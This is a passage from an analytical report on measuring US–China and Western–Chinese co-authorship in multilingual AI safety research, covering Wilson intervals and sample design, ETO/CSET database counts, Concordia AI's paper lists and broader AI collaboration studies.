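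$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For $\hat{p} = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the midpoint is 0.211 and the distance to either end is 0.193, so the interval runs from 1.8% to 40.4%. The other versions of the count are no more precise:

| Count | Joint share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10, the main rule | 10.0% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
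| 2 of 10, with Singapore as Western | 20.0% | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| 1 of 11, if *IndicJR* is not joint | 9.1% | 1.6% to 37.7% |
| 2 of 11, if *IndicJR* is joint | 18.2% | 5.1% to 47.7% |
| 1 of the 4 papers with a mainland affiliation | 25.0% | 4.6% to 69.9% |

The main result is consistent with as few as one paper in fifty being joint, or as many as two in five. It is some evidence against most papers being joint, but few people would have expected that.

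The real uncertainty is larger, because the list is not a random sample. It comes from two parts of a review that had its own search terms and focused on low-resource languages. The list leaves out sixteen studies of methods for making models safer, which are in another part of the review, and their authors may work in different places. Several of the eleven are also well-known papers that later studies use as standard tests, and such papers may be more or less likely than others to have international teams.

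The ten papers are also not independent, although the interval is calculated as if they were. PolyGuard and PolygloToxicityPrompts share four authors, so they are closer to one observation of how a particular group works than to two.

The next step would be to read the title pages of all 50 studies in the review. If five were joint, the interval would be 4.3% to 21.4%, which would be an improvement but would still apply only to the studies this review selected, not to the whole field.

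### Designing a full count

A proper count should start with a sampling frame, meaning a list of all the papers that could be chosen. For multilingual safety, it would need to combine at least four kinds of source:

- the ACL Anthology, which holds the papers from the main language technology conferences and their workshops
- the proceedings of machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR
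- preprints
- Chinese databases such as CNKI and Wanfang, which index journals published in Chinese

The English search could combine words for safety (safety, jailbreak, toxicity, refusal, guardrail) with words for language. All ten abstracts in the small count contain both "safety" and "multilingual", so searching for those two words would have found them, but this is a weak test because the review's own search used similar terms. The abstract of a study of Chinese alone need not contain the word "multilingual", so the search also needs the names of individual languages, starting with Chinese, Mandarin and Cantonese.

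The Chinese search would need its own terms, including 大语言模型 (large language model), 越狱 (jailbreak), 有害内容 (harmful content), 多语言 (multilingual), and the names of minority languages such as 藏语 (Tibetan) and 维吾尔语 (Uyghur). The common word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so searching for it will return many network security papers that someone has to remove by hand.

Including Chinese-language journals could considerably change the share of joint papers. If 30 of 200 papers in English are joint, the share is 15%. Adding 100 papers in Chinese, only one of them joint, would lower it to about 10%. Both figures are valid, so the study should report the share for papers in English and the share for all papers separately.

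Without duplicates, the sampling frame may contain only a few hundred papers. Coding them all would then be simplest and would remove sampling error. If there are too many, a random sample drawn separately from the English and Chinese papers would do, provided the analysis weights each group by its size.

Two people should then decide independently whether each paper belongs in the field, because some cases are debatable. The Polish study, for example, tests whether misspellings change how a model classifies reviews, contract clauses and online messages. This is relevant to safety filters, but it doesn't test whether models give harmful answers. Excluding the study would make the joint share in the small count one in nine.

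The same two people should record every author's institutions and cities rather than label each paper "joint" or "Chinese-only". A short program can assign those labels afterwards, and anyone who disagrees about how to classify Singapore or Hong Kong can change the rule without reopening the papers. The record should also include the version read, the order of each author's affiliations, any company listed without a city, and any footnote about a visit or an internship.

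Cohen's kappa would be a suitable measure of their agreement, with $p_o$ as the proportion of papers on which the coders agree and $p_e$ as the proportion expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa can look low when a class is rare, so the study should also publish the raw agreement. Suppose both coders mark the same 6 papers out of 100 as joint, and each marks 2 more that the other doesn't. They agree on 96% of the papers, but chance alone would produce 85% agreement, so kappa is only 0.73. Ning and colleagues report 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, for ratings of how severe a harmful text is. Reading title pages ought to be easier than judging content, so coders who scored lower than that on affiliations would need clearer instructions.

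The sample size depends on what the study has to distinguish. Take a joint share of 5%, which would make such papers a rarity, and one of 15%, which would make them a regular part of the field. A simple rule is to pick a cutoff and favour 15% if the number of joint papers reaches it, and 5% if it doesn't. The chances of error follow from the binomial distribution:

| Papers in the sample | Joint papers needed to favour 15% | Chance of error if the true share is 5% | Chance of error if the true share is 15% |
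|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 or more | 3.0% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2.8% | 5.5% |

A sample of 60 papers would meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the higher share, and 100 would leave a comfortable margin. The 49 papers on languages other than English in the earlier review of ACL conferences would be slightly too few. Comparing two groups, such as papers from 2023 and papers from 2026, would take about 141 papers in each to detect a difference between 5% in one and 15% in the other, by the standard formula for two proportions at the 5% significance level and 80% power. All these figures assume independent papers, so a sample with several papers from the same research group should be somewhat larger.

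A true share between the two would be harder to determine. If 10 of 100 papers were joint, the Wilson interval would run from 5.5% to 17.4%, which includes 15%.

A larger sample also would not resolve the disagreement over definitions. In the small count, treating Singapore as Western raised the joint share by ten percentage points, the full difference between 5% and 15%. If papers like MultiJail are as common in the full field as in that count, the choice of rule would affect the result more than the sampling error in 100 papers, so the study should publish the result under each rule.

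## CSET's database counts of AI safety papers by country

Reading title pages is practical for a few hundred papers, but a field with tens of thousands requires software to find the papers and look up the authors' countries. ETO, the CSET project whose counting rules appear above, does this for AI safety as a whole. Its totals include some multilingual safety papers but don't label them, so the totals are indirect evidence about who writes such papers.

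### How ETO finds the papers

The counts draw on the Merged Academic Corpus, in which ETO combines records of over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources. One program identifies the articles about AI, and a second, the safety classifier, identifies which of those are about safety. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, bias and alignment with human values, but not research agendas or most work on privacy. The definition is deliberately broad, so a paper on jailbreaks in Zulu would qualify, as would one on explaining how a model reads X-rays.

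To build the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them matching keywords or publication years, and used them to roughly label the classifier's training data, which included 15,000 articles that nobody had read. ETO reports a precision of 73.1%, meaning about three in four of the articles the classifier selects are about safety, and a recall of 79.8%, meaning it finds about four in five of the safety articles.

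ETO's current tables imply a total of about 56,000 articles. If the error rates hold for the whole corpus, about 41,000 of these are about safety, and the classifier has missed about 10,000 more. The errors largely cancel out in the total, but may not in each country's count.

The published counts include only articles with an English title or abstract. An article in Chinese with an English abstract can qualify, but the corpus often has no record of it. Many Chinese articles appear only in journals based in China that ETO's sources don't cover, and ETO says that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to sources they once used.

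Nobody knows how many safety articles this leaves out. About 5,000 would bring China level with the United States. As with the reviews limited to English, the omission probably raises the apparent share of joint papers.

### The figures for 2019–2024

The latest figures come from ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated on 11 August 2026. "Highly cited" here means the 10% of articles in each year with the most citations.

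| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 4% |

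Singapore is not among the ten largest producers, but it ranks seventh for highly cited articles.

The United States leads China in highly cited articles mostly because it publishes more articles overall. About 13.9% of American articles are highly cited, compared with 13.5% of Chinese ones. American articles do average more citations (48 against 36), partly because the most successful ones are cited very heavily.

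Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles, with 646. Tsinghua University follows with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, ahead of MIT (452), Stanford (445) and Berkeley (412). Among highly cited articles, Tsinghua is first with 145 and Carnegie Mellon second with 126. The leading Chinese companies are Tencent (162 articles), Alibaba (125) and Baidu (76), while Microsoft has 326. Each institution gets full credit for a co-authored paper, so these counts don't show how many papers the institutions share.

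### Why the US share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO has published similar figures twice before. *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024) covered 2017–2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) covered 2018–2023. In the table below, article numbers marked "about" are either ETO's rounded totals or estimates based on its percentages.

| Period | All articles | US articles | US share | Chinese articles | Chinese share | US share of highly cited | Chinese share of highly cited |
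|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 12,000 | 40% | about 3,600 | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 13,500 | 30% | about 5,400 | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 11,829 | 21% | 6,772 | 12% | 30% | 16% |

In CSET's counts, the US share of AI safety papers fell by half in two years while China's share stayed about the same. Much of this pattern seems to be an artifact of the data.

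The best evidence is that the number of American articles fell by about 1,700 between the second and third periods. The two periods share five years, so the third only drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output grew over those years, so the count should have risen. Some articles that ETO used to credit to the United States must have left the corpus, lost their country label or been credited to another country.

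ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two changes to the corpus that could have caused the drop. ETO replaced most of its suppliers' affiliation data with the output of its own system for matching authors to organisations and countries. The new system added over 3.5 million country affiliations but also corrected old ones, and ETO warned that some counts had fallen as a result. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost roughly 7% of its publications. That loss is too small to explain the drop, since it would only reduce 13,500 to about 12,600, and ETO found that it was fairly even across regions. The new affiliation data are therefore the more likely cause.

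They can't explain the earlier fall from 40% to 30%, which came before the change. Between those two releases, the total grew by about 15,000 articles, but the American count grew by only about 1,500. If the corpus had otherwise stayed the same, the US share of articles from 2023 alone would have been between 10% and 20%, compared with an average of 40% over the previous six years. So large a drop in American research in a single year seems unlikely. Many of the newest articles probably had no country data yet, and ETO warns that its records for the latest two years may be incomplete.

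ETO includes articles with no country recorded in its total, which lowers every country's share. The published tables don't include a count of these articles, but a rough check suggests there are many. The counts for the ten leading countries add up to 31,796, or about 57% of all articles. Japan is tenth with 931, so the next ten countries can have at most 931 each, which would bring the top 20 to no more than 75%. In the Scopus study by Azmi and colleagues, which also used whole counting, the top 20 countries added up to 118% of the records. The two databases define AI safety differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

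The figures for highly cited articles suggest the same thing. The American, Chinese and European shares added up to 93% in the first release and 79% in the second. Either researchers elsewhere suddenly became far more prominent, or more of the articles had no recorded country.

The safety classifier is a less likely cause, since ETO lists no new version of it among the major changes to the corpus in this period. An unchanged classifier can still distort a trend, for instance if a growing share of its false positives comes from countries other than the United States.

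Still, part of the change is real, because the growth rates for 2019–2024 all come from a single version of the corpus and so can't result from revisions between releases. The American rate is 66%, the lowest among the top ten countries, and China's is 365%. If both countries grew steadily, the United States went from about 1,500 articles a year to 2,500 and China from about 460 to 2,100, which would have cut the American lead from more than three to one to about 1.2 to one. The institutional rankings fit this too. ETO's 2018–2023 figures put Tsinghua fifth, the only non-American institution in the top ten. It has risen since, although the new affiliation data may have helped.

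China's share may therefore have risen considerably, even though the published figure stayed at 12%. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of articles had a known country in the first release and 60% in the third. Among those articles, the US share would have fallen from 44% to 35%, while China's would have risen from 13% to 20%. A moderate American decline and a clear Chinese rise fit the evidence better than the published percentages do.

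### What the shares say about joint papers

Let $a$ be the US share of all articles, $b$ China's share, and $j$ the share with authors in both countries. The joint articles are part of each country's total, so $j$ can't be larger than either $a$ or $b$. The articles with an author in at least one of the two countries make up $a + b - j$ of the total, which can't be more than 1. Together these give:

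$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \le j \le \min(a, b)$$

The lower limit is above zero only when the two shares add up to more than 100%. If they were 70% and 60%, at least 30% of articles would have to be joint. With 21% and 12%, the lower limit is zero, so joint articles could make up anywhere from 0 to 12% of all articles, or up to 6,772 of them. The same calculation for highly cited articles gives a range of 0 to 16%.

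Replacing the United States with the whole West doesn't narrow the range. The Western share is larger than 21%, but it would have to exceed 88% to raise the lower limit above zero.

Research on bias in AI, which falls within ETO's definition of safety, suggests where in such a range the true figure might lie. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 papers with American authors, 60 with Chinese authors and 13 with both. Given the first two totals, the number of joint papers could have been anywhere from 0 to 60. The 13 joint papers are 22% of the Chinese papers and 3% of the American ones. Germany also has 60 papers, 14 of them with American co-authors, so in this field Chinese researchers worked with American ones about as often as German researchers did.

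If 22% of China's AI safety articles also had American co-authors, there would be about 1,500 joint articles, or 2.6% of the total. That estimate is based on only 60 papers. The Wilson interval for 13 out of 60 runs from 13% to 34%, or between 900 and 2,300 articles. The two countries may also cooperate more or less often on bias research than on the rest of AI safety.

### Actual collaboration figures

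ETO's Country Activity Tracker (*CAT*), last updated on 11 December 2025, counts joint papers directly. Anyone can download its data, which give the number of joint papers for each pair of countries, year and field. The fields include AI safety and large language models. According to ETO, though, each field has its own table, so the files don't show how many joint papers belong to both fields, as papers on the safety of language models would.

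*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tracker's AI safety data to show which countries American researchers publish with. China overtook the United Kingdom as their most frequent partner in 2017 and has kept that position since. A large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. If that also holds for 2019–2024, fewer than half of the 11,829 American articles can have Chinese co-authors, which lowers the upper limit on joint articles from 12% of all articles to about 10.5%. If two-thirds of the American articles have no foreign co-author, the limit falls to 7%.

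China ranks first partly because it publishes nearly three times as many safety articles as the United Kingdom. But in the bias papers counted by *Whose fairness?*, the United Kingdom has 29 joint papers with the United States, more than twice as many as China.

These findings are also rather old for research on language models. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends before most of the work on multilingual safety began. Yong and colleagues found 49 papers on languages other than English at ACL conferences, and 43 of them are from those two years. Bucknall and colleagues' analysis also predates ETO's new affiliation data, which may have changed the counts. In AI as a whole, ETO found that joint US–China papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021.

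The Tracker would be a poor tool for studying multilingual safety even if ETO added it as a field. ETO leaves out any year in which two countries have fewer than 25 joint papers, because errors in matching authors to countries could account for much of such a small number. In a field with a few hundred papers in total, the US and China might never publish 25 joint papers in a year.

CSET's counts for each pair of countries do at least set limits on the number of papers that China shares with the West. That number can't be smaller than China's largest count with any one Western country, or larger than the sum of its counts with all of them. If China had 900 joint papers with the United States, 300 with the United Kingdom and none with other Western countries, the total would be between 900 and 1,200, depending on how many papers had authors in all three countries.

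ETO's Map of Science, which groups articles into clusters by their connections, has no equivalent count. Its detailed view lists the ten countries with the most articles in each cluster. ETO used these lists for 18 clusters related to trustworthy AI and found that the United States and China led, but these are also participation figures. The clusters are a snapshot, and ETO says they can't be traced back through time.

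A better estimate is possible because ETO publishes its safety labels for OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works. It produces these labels with the same classifiers it uses for its own corpus, and CSET (2026) released a version of the dataset on 25 May. A researcher could take the articles labelled as AI safety, keep those whose abstracts mention "multilingual" or the name of a language, and look up the authors' countries in OpenAlex. This would give the missing number of papers with an author in China or the West, which could then be used to calculate the share written jointly.

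Missing affiliations would still be a problem, and they could affect joint papers more than others. Suppose the database identifies each country on a paper with probability $q$, independently of the rest. It then recognises a fraction $q$ of the papers with Chinese authors but only $q^2$ of those with both Chinese and American authors. The measured joint share of China's papers is therefore $q$ times its true value, so with $q = 0.7$ a true share of 30% would look like 21%. If affiliations are instead missing for whole papers at random, the count shrinks but the share stays about right. Checking about a hundred title pages by hand would show which case is closer to the truth.

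## Concordia AI's counts of Chinese frontier safety papers

Concordia AI keeps a list of Chinese papers on the safety of the most capable AI systems, which is far smaller than ETO's list. Ng, who works there, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a "Beijing based social enterprise" that works on AI safety and governance. Its best-known publication is the series *State of AI Safety in China*. The first edition, about 160 pages long, appeared in October 2023 under the name Concordia Consulting, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023). Most of the series covers laws, diplomacy and company practice, but it also counts research papers, and the list behind the counts is public.

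Concordia has a stake in how the field looks. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, its founder, Tse (2025), cites the growth in papers as a reason for American leaders to take safety more seriously. It also works with some of the institutions whose papers it counts. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes a risk management framework that Concordia published with Shanghai AI Lab, one of the leading groups on its list. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), though the two agreed the fee beforehand and DeepSeek couldn't veto the findings. In *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, Maxwell (2026) reports that Concordia visited OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026 to discuss international cooperation. None of this shows that the counts are wrong, but choosing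 which papers to count takes judgement, so it helps that outsiders can check the list.

### Which papers count as Chinese

For the second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia collected preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that dealt with the safety of frontier models and had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". It uses "frontier models" to mean mainly large general-purpose models, along with AI for scientific research. To keep the list clearly defined, it left out many safety papers on smaller models. A paper on a small toxicity filter for Uyghur would therefore not qualify, although it is clearly multilingual safety research. Concordia also left out work on computer security, such as protecting a model's files from theft, but kept research on misuse and on attacks that make a model misbehave, such as jailbreaks.

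The report's methodology slides set no threshold for "substantial" and refer readers to a guide in the database. Several of the report's examples suggest that Concordia AI interprets the term broadly.

Concordia names ByteDance's Responsible AI team as one of 11 key Chinese safety groups and mentions three of its papers, two on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) and one on watermarks for machine-written text. But it omits the team from its chart of the groups' locations because "researchers based in the US conducted the relevant AI safety research". If everyone who wrote one of these papers worked in the United States, the paper would be Western-only by location but still appear on a list of Chinese research.

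Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's lab in China, is also among the key groups. So either a Chinese parent company or a location in China seems to be enough for inclusion. The report's examples also include work led by a professor at the University of Hong Kong and a study by an international team with one professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

| Example | Link with China | Class by location |
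|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's US-based safety staff | Parent company | Western-only, unless a co-author works elsewhere |
| Microsoft Research Asia with the University of Science and Technology of China | Location | Chinese-only, if all the Microsoft authors work in mainland China |
| Team led from the University of Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Third-country, unless it has both mainland and Western members |
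| International team with a Shanghai professor | One mainland author | Joint, if any of the others works in the West |

These examples could fall into any of the four classes, so the number of papers on Concordia's list is not quite China's whole count. Some papers on the list may have no author in mainland China. The list may also omit papers on which a mainland author played a minor part, most of which would be joint papers or papers with third-country partners.

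Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, says that the database covers papers "by Chinese institutions", whereas the earlier description referred to Chinese authors. The new wording fits ByteDance better, since its staff in the United States work for a Chinese institution whatever their nationality. It leaves unclear how large a part the institution must play in a joint paper.

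### From 6 papers a month to 57

| Period | Papers per month | Type of figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| 2023, from April | About 7 | Average | Concordia AI |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | Average | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Apparently one month | News report on the 2026 edition |
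| April 2026 | 57 | Apparently one month | News report on the 2026 edition |

The first four figures overlap, so they can be used to check whether the new wording changed the count. At 7 papers a month, the total for April to December 2023 is 63. The earlier edition lists about 42 of those before November, leaving 21 for November and December. It also lists just under 90 papers from November to April, so nearly 70 must date from January to April 2024, or about 17 a month. That is close to the 18 a month in the later review. Changing "authors" to "institutions" therefore seems to have made little difference to the total, although it may have removed a few papers and added others.

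Output also seems to have risen sharply around the end of 2023 and then stayed level. Concordia AI agrees, and suggests that interest may have levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT.

Tse wrote in 2025 that the number of frontier safety papers in China had more than doubled in a year, but gave no figure. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. It attributes the numbers to Concordia AI's July 2026 report, which Concordia announced on 14 July together with an interactive website. A rise from 18 papers a month to 36 would roughly match Tse's statement.

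The last two figures are less reliable than the averages, because the number of papers would vary from month to month even if nothing about the field changed. If papers appeared independently of each other, the difference of 21 between the two months would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 40. So output probably grew between them, but the rate is very uncertain. Researchers also tend to post papers around conference deadlines, which makes single months even less reliable.

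EconoTimes doesn't describe the selection rule behind the 2026 figures, so some of the increase since 2024 could come from a broader definition or a more thorough search. Safety research on large models has also grown quickly outside China, and Concordia's series has no Western counterpart to show whether Chinese output grew faster.

Concordia counted 18 papers a month in 2024, or a little over 200 for the year. That is about a tenth of the Chinese safety articles that ETO's growth rates imply for 2024. ETO defines safety much more broadly, so both figures can be right.

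### Key groups and anchor authors

Concordia also uses the list to identify leading research groups. For each paper it notes the last two or three authors, whom it calls anchor authors because they probably guided the work. It calls a group "key" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more frontier safety papers.

| Edition | Key groups | Details |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 13 | Lower bar for inclusion |
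| May 2024 | 11 | Two company labs |
| December 2024 | 24 | Five company labs |
| July 2026 | 28 | 20 at universities |

The number of groups fell from 13 to 11 because Concordia changed its method. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, it introduced the three-paper rule, dropped five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

Concordia AI suggests that the later increase from 11 to 24 groups could mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. But if the three papers needed to qualify could date from any time since April 2023, the increase could also be because researchers had longer to reach that threshold. The monthly averages imply that the database grew from about 130 papers in the spring of 2024 to 270 by December, so the number of papers and the number of groups both roughly doubled.

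By the same reasoning, the 2026 figure looks low. Even at 30 papers a month, the database would have gained 480 papers in the 16 months after December 2024 and nearly tripled in size, yet the number of key groups rose only from 24 to 28. It seems more likely that Concordia raised its threshold for key groups again or stopped counting older papers than that the established groups wrote most of the new papers. If so, the two counts aren't comparable.

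Anchor authors could be useful for studying cooperation because their locations suggest which country's group led a joint paper. If the last authors are all in Shanghai, for example, a Chinese group probably ran the project. However, Concordia uses the rule only to find Chinese groups and doesn't publish how often the anchor authors are abroad. The rule is also crude for short author lists, since on a four-author paper such as *BabelSafe*, the last three are everyone except the first author.

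EconoTimes reports that Shanghai AI Lab "co-authored" roughly one in ten of the papers in the 2026 edition. That figure doesn't show co-authorship with the West, because the lab's partners could all be Chinese universities.

### Foreign partners and other languages

Neither the 2024 edition's chapter on technical research nor the review published in 2025 gives the number of papers with foreign co-authors. The review does cite three papers as strong examples of international collaboration, all about AI in science: one on the risks of AI agents, one on safety in chemistry, and one on a range of scientific tasks. Three papers would be 1.4% of the roughly 207 listed for 2024. That is a minimum for international papers, since Concordia was only giving examples, but the share with both Chinese and Western co-authors could be lower because the review doesn't name the partners' countries.

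The slides in *The State of AI Safety in China* describe about two dozen papers. Four have two named partners, both in China, such as Peking University and WeChat AI. Only one paper has an explicitly international team. But the slides often name only a paper's leading Chinese group and omit the other institutions, so one in 24 is not a reliable estimate of how often Chinese researchers work with foreign ones.

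Only one of the two dozen papers is plainly about several languages. Researchers at Tianjin University's Natural Language Processing Laboratory examined whether value alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human values, can be controlled across languages. The slide lists no other institution, so the paper appears to have no co-authors from outside China. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab, tests models for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony, so it probably covers only Chinese.

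Concordia AI sorts the papers it counts into alignment, robustness, systemic safety and three kinds of monitoring, with no category for language. The Tianjin paper is under alignment, and a paper on jailbreaks in Thai would be under robustness, so finding the multilingual papers requires going through the whole list. A quick start would be to search the titles for "multilingual", "cross-lingual" and "Chinese", as Concordia AI did for "agent", which it found in the titles of 17 papers from 2024. This search would miss papers that mention their test languages only in the abstract.

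In the review of ACL conferences, 22.5% of papers were on languages other than English. If multilingual papers are as common on Concordia's list, about 60 of its 270 papers up to December 2024 would be multilingual. One person could read those title pages in a day or two, but would have to take each author's location from the paper itself, because of cases like ByteDance's.

That would give the share of Chinese multilingual papers with Western co-authors, but only for research on frontier models. Calculating the share of joint papers in the whole field would also require a count of Western-only papers, which Concordia's list includes only by accident.

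### Growth without cooperation, and cooperation without papers

Concordia's monthly series doesn't separate joint papers from purely Chinese ones, so readers can't tell from it whether cooperation is growing. For example, 9 joint papers among the 36 in June 2025 would be a 25% share. By April 2026, that share would have fallen to 16% if none of the 21 additional papers had a Western author, or risen to 53% if all of them did.

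Politics gives some reason to expect co-authorship to fall. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with listed organisations or transferring technology to them. AI Frontiers notes that the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but that the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI and it is sure to discourage exchange. An American professor might reasonably decide that a joint paper isn't worth the trouble, while the Chinese researcher publishes without them and the paper still adds to Concordia's count.

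Chinese and Western specialists also cooperate without producing research papers. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes two standards for testing the security of AI systems, published in April 2024. Employees of the Chinese company Ant Group wrote most of one, and the contributors and reviewers of the two included people from OpenAI, Google, Baidu and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers, Shanghai AI Lab also used Inspect, a program from the British government's AI Security Institute, in its own tests of frontier risks.

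## US–China co-authorship in AI research as a whole

Several large studies count papers with authors in both the US and China, but they cover AI research in general. Safety makes up only about 2% of that research, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so the overall rates would hardly change if safety researchers in the two countries stopped working together. The rates are still useful as a baseline, once it is clear what each study measured. The findings appear to conflict. Some researchers describe a field splitting into two camps, while others name China as the West's leading partner.

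### Four phases since 2000

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, traced international collaboration in AI through 1.4 million Web of Science publications from 2000 to 2025. They divide the period into four phases:

- 2000–2009: a network with a single centre, led by Western countries
- 2010–2016: China's rise, which gave the network a second centre
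- 2017–2021: a peak in collaboration, despite growing political strain
- 2022–2025: "strategic bifurcation", in which rivalry pulls the network apart

Zhang and colleagues' network analysis compares how central the two countries are and finds that China leads in publication volume while the United States keeps more structural influence. Centrality covers several measures of how much a node matters, including degree and strength, defined earlier, and betweenness, which reflects how often a country lies on the shortest route between two others. To illustrate such an asymmetry, suppose China has 10,000 joint papers with three countries, while the United States has 8,000 with twenty countries that rarely work with each other. China has the greater strength, but the United States has the greater degree and connects many more pairs of countries.

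In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Zhang says that the share of joint Chinese-American publications has been declining in recent years and that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. This decline alone would not mean that the research network has bifurcated, with countries linking mostly to others in their own group, because third countries could go on working with both. But Zhang also describes one cluster forming around China and another around the United States. The split is not complete, since the study recommends strengthening the "bridge" nations that work with both sides.

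The overall decline is more convincing than the 2022 start date. A peak in 2019 falls in the middle of the third phase, so the partnership was already weakening before the fourth began. The fourth phase also covers only four years, and the records for the latest year may be incomplete.

### Fewer joint papers than expected

Another network study puts the start of the separation much earlier. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) used nearly two million AI papers from OpenAlex, published between 1990 and 2021, to test whether two countries collaborate more than their size would predict. In 2021, for example, researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia, but the papers with France were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and only 5% of Italy's.

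For each year they generated random networks that keep, on average, every country's number of partners and total number of collaborations. They then compared the real number of joint papers $w$ with the average $\bar{w}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the random networks:

$$z = \frac{w - \bar{w}}{\sigma}$$

A $z$-score above 2 means that two countries collaborate significantly more than expected. From 2000 to 2021 the number of US–China papers rose, but the US–China $z$-score fell because the number expected from the two countries' growing totals rose faster. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern. Two other ways of randomising the network gave similar results.

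The US and China can be each other's main partner and still co-author fewer papers than expected. If countries were paired at random on papers, the two largest collaborators would share more papers than any other pair.

Gallo and colleagues see the shortfall as a sign that the two countries are holding back from working together. But they also found that the most productive European countries, such as Germany, France and Italy, are diverging from one another without a comparable rivalry to explain it. Scores may be falling partly because several large research systems are growing at once and each is finding more partners at home or among smaller neighbours.

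The findings on third countries support Zhang's two clusters more strongly. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, although they had similar total numbers of international collaborations. Over the longer period, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved the other way. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A Western country's ties with China therefore can't be inferred from those of the United States.

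### Counts and rankings

Reports of close US–China ties mostly rest on counts of joint papers or rankings of partners. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), an article on that year's AI Index, gives 9,660 joint papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. The United States and the United Kingdom, the next most frequent pair, had 3,560. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) announces a study by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science. Hook used the publications database Dimensions and found that China was the top AI research collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

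Such a ranking doesn't show whether the partnership is growing. On the 2021 figures, US–China papers could have fallen by 60% and still outnumbered US–UK ones. Hook also found that China depends less on these partners than they do on China, as one would expect given that China's AI output in 2024 equalled that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined.

The AI Index also shows that figures for the latest year can be misleading. Feng, in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, reported that joint papers fell from more than 10,000 in 2020 to 9,660 in 2021. Raymond Perrault, co-chair of the Index's steering committee, said it was unclear whether the dip reflected a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* that the next edition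 of the Index reported growth of 2.1% for the same year. ETO's data also show a small rise, so a lag in the data is the most likely explanation for the dip.

Totals over longer periods also vary. *AI entanglements*, a mainly Europe-focused report by the German China think tank MERICS, cites a count of 64,325 US–China papers from 2010 to 2021. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) uses ETO's data to give a total of just over 46,000 for the past decade. The second total is smaller even though its period includes the more productive recent years, so the databases must differ in their coverage or their definition of AI. Comparing a count from one database with a later count from another is therefore not a reliable way to find a trend.

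### How joint papers can rise while their share falls

Three other measures account for the size of the two research systems. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides joint papers by each country's own output, using about 497,000 papers from leading AI conferences and journals from 1990 to 2021. The share of American papers with Chinese co-authors rose, but the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors slipped after 2017. Both shares count the same joint papers but divide them by different national totals.

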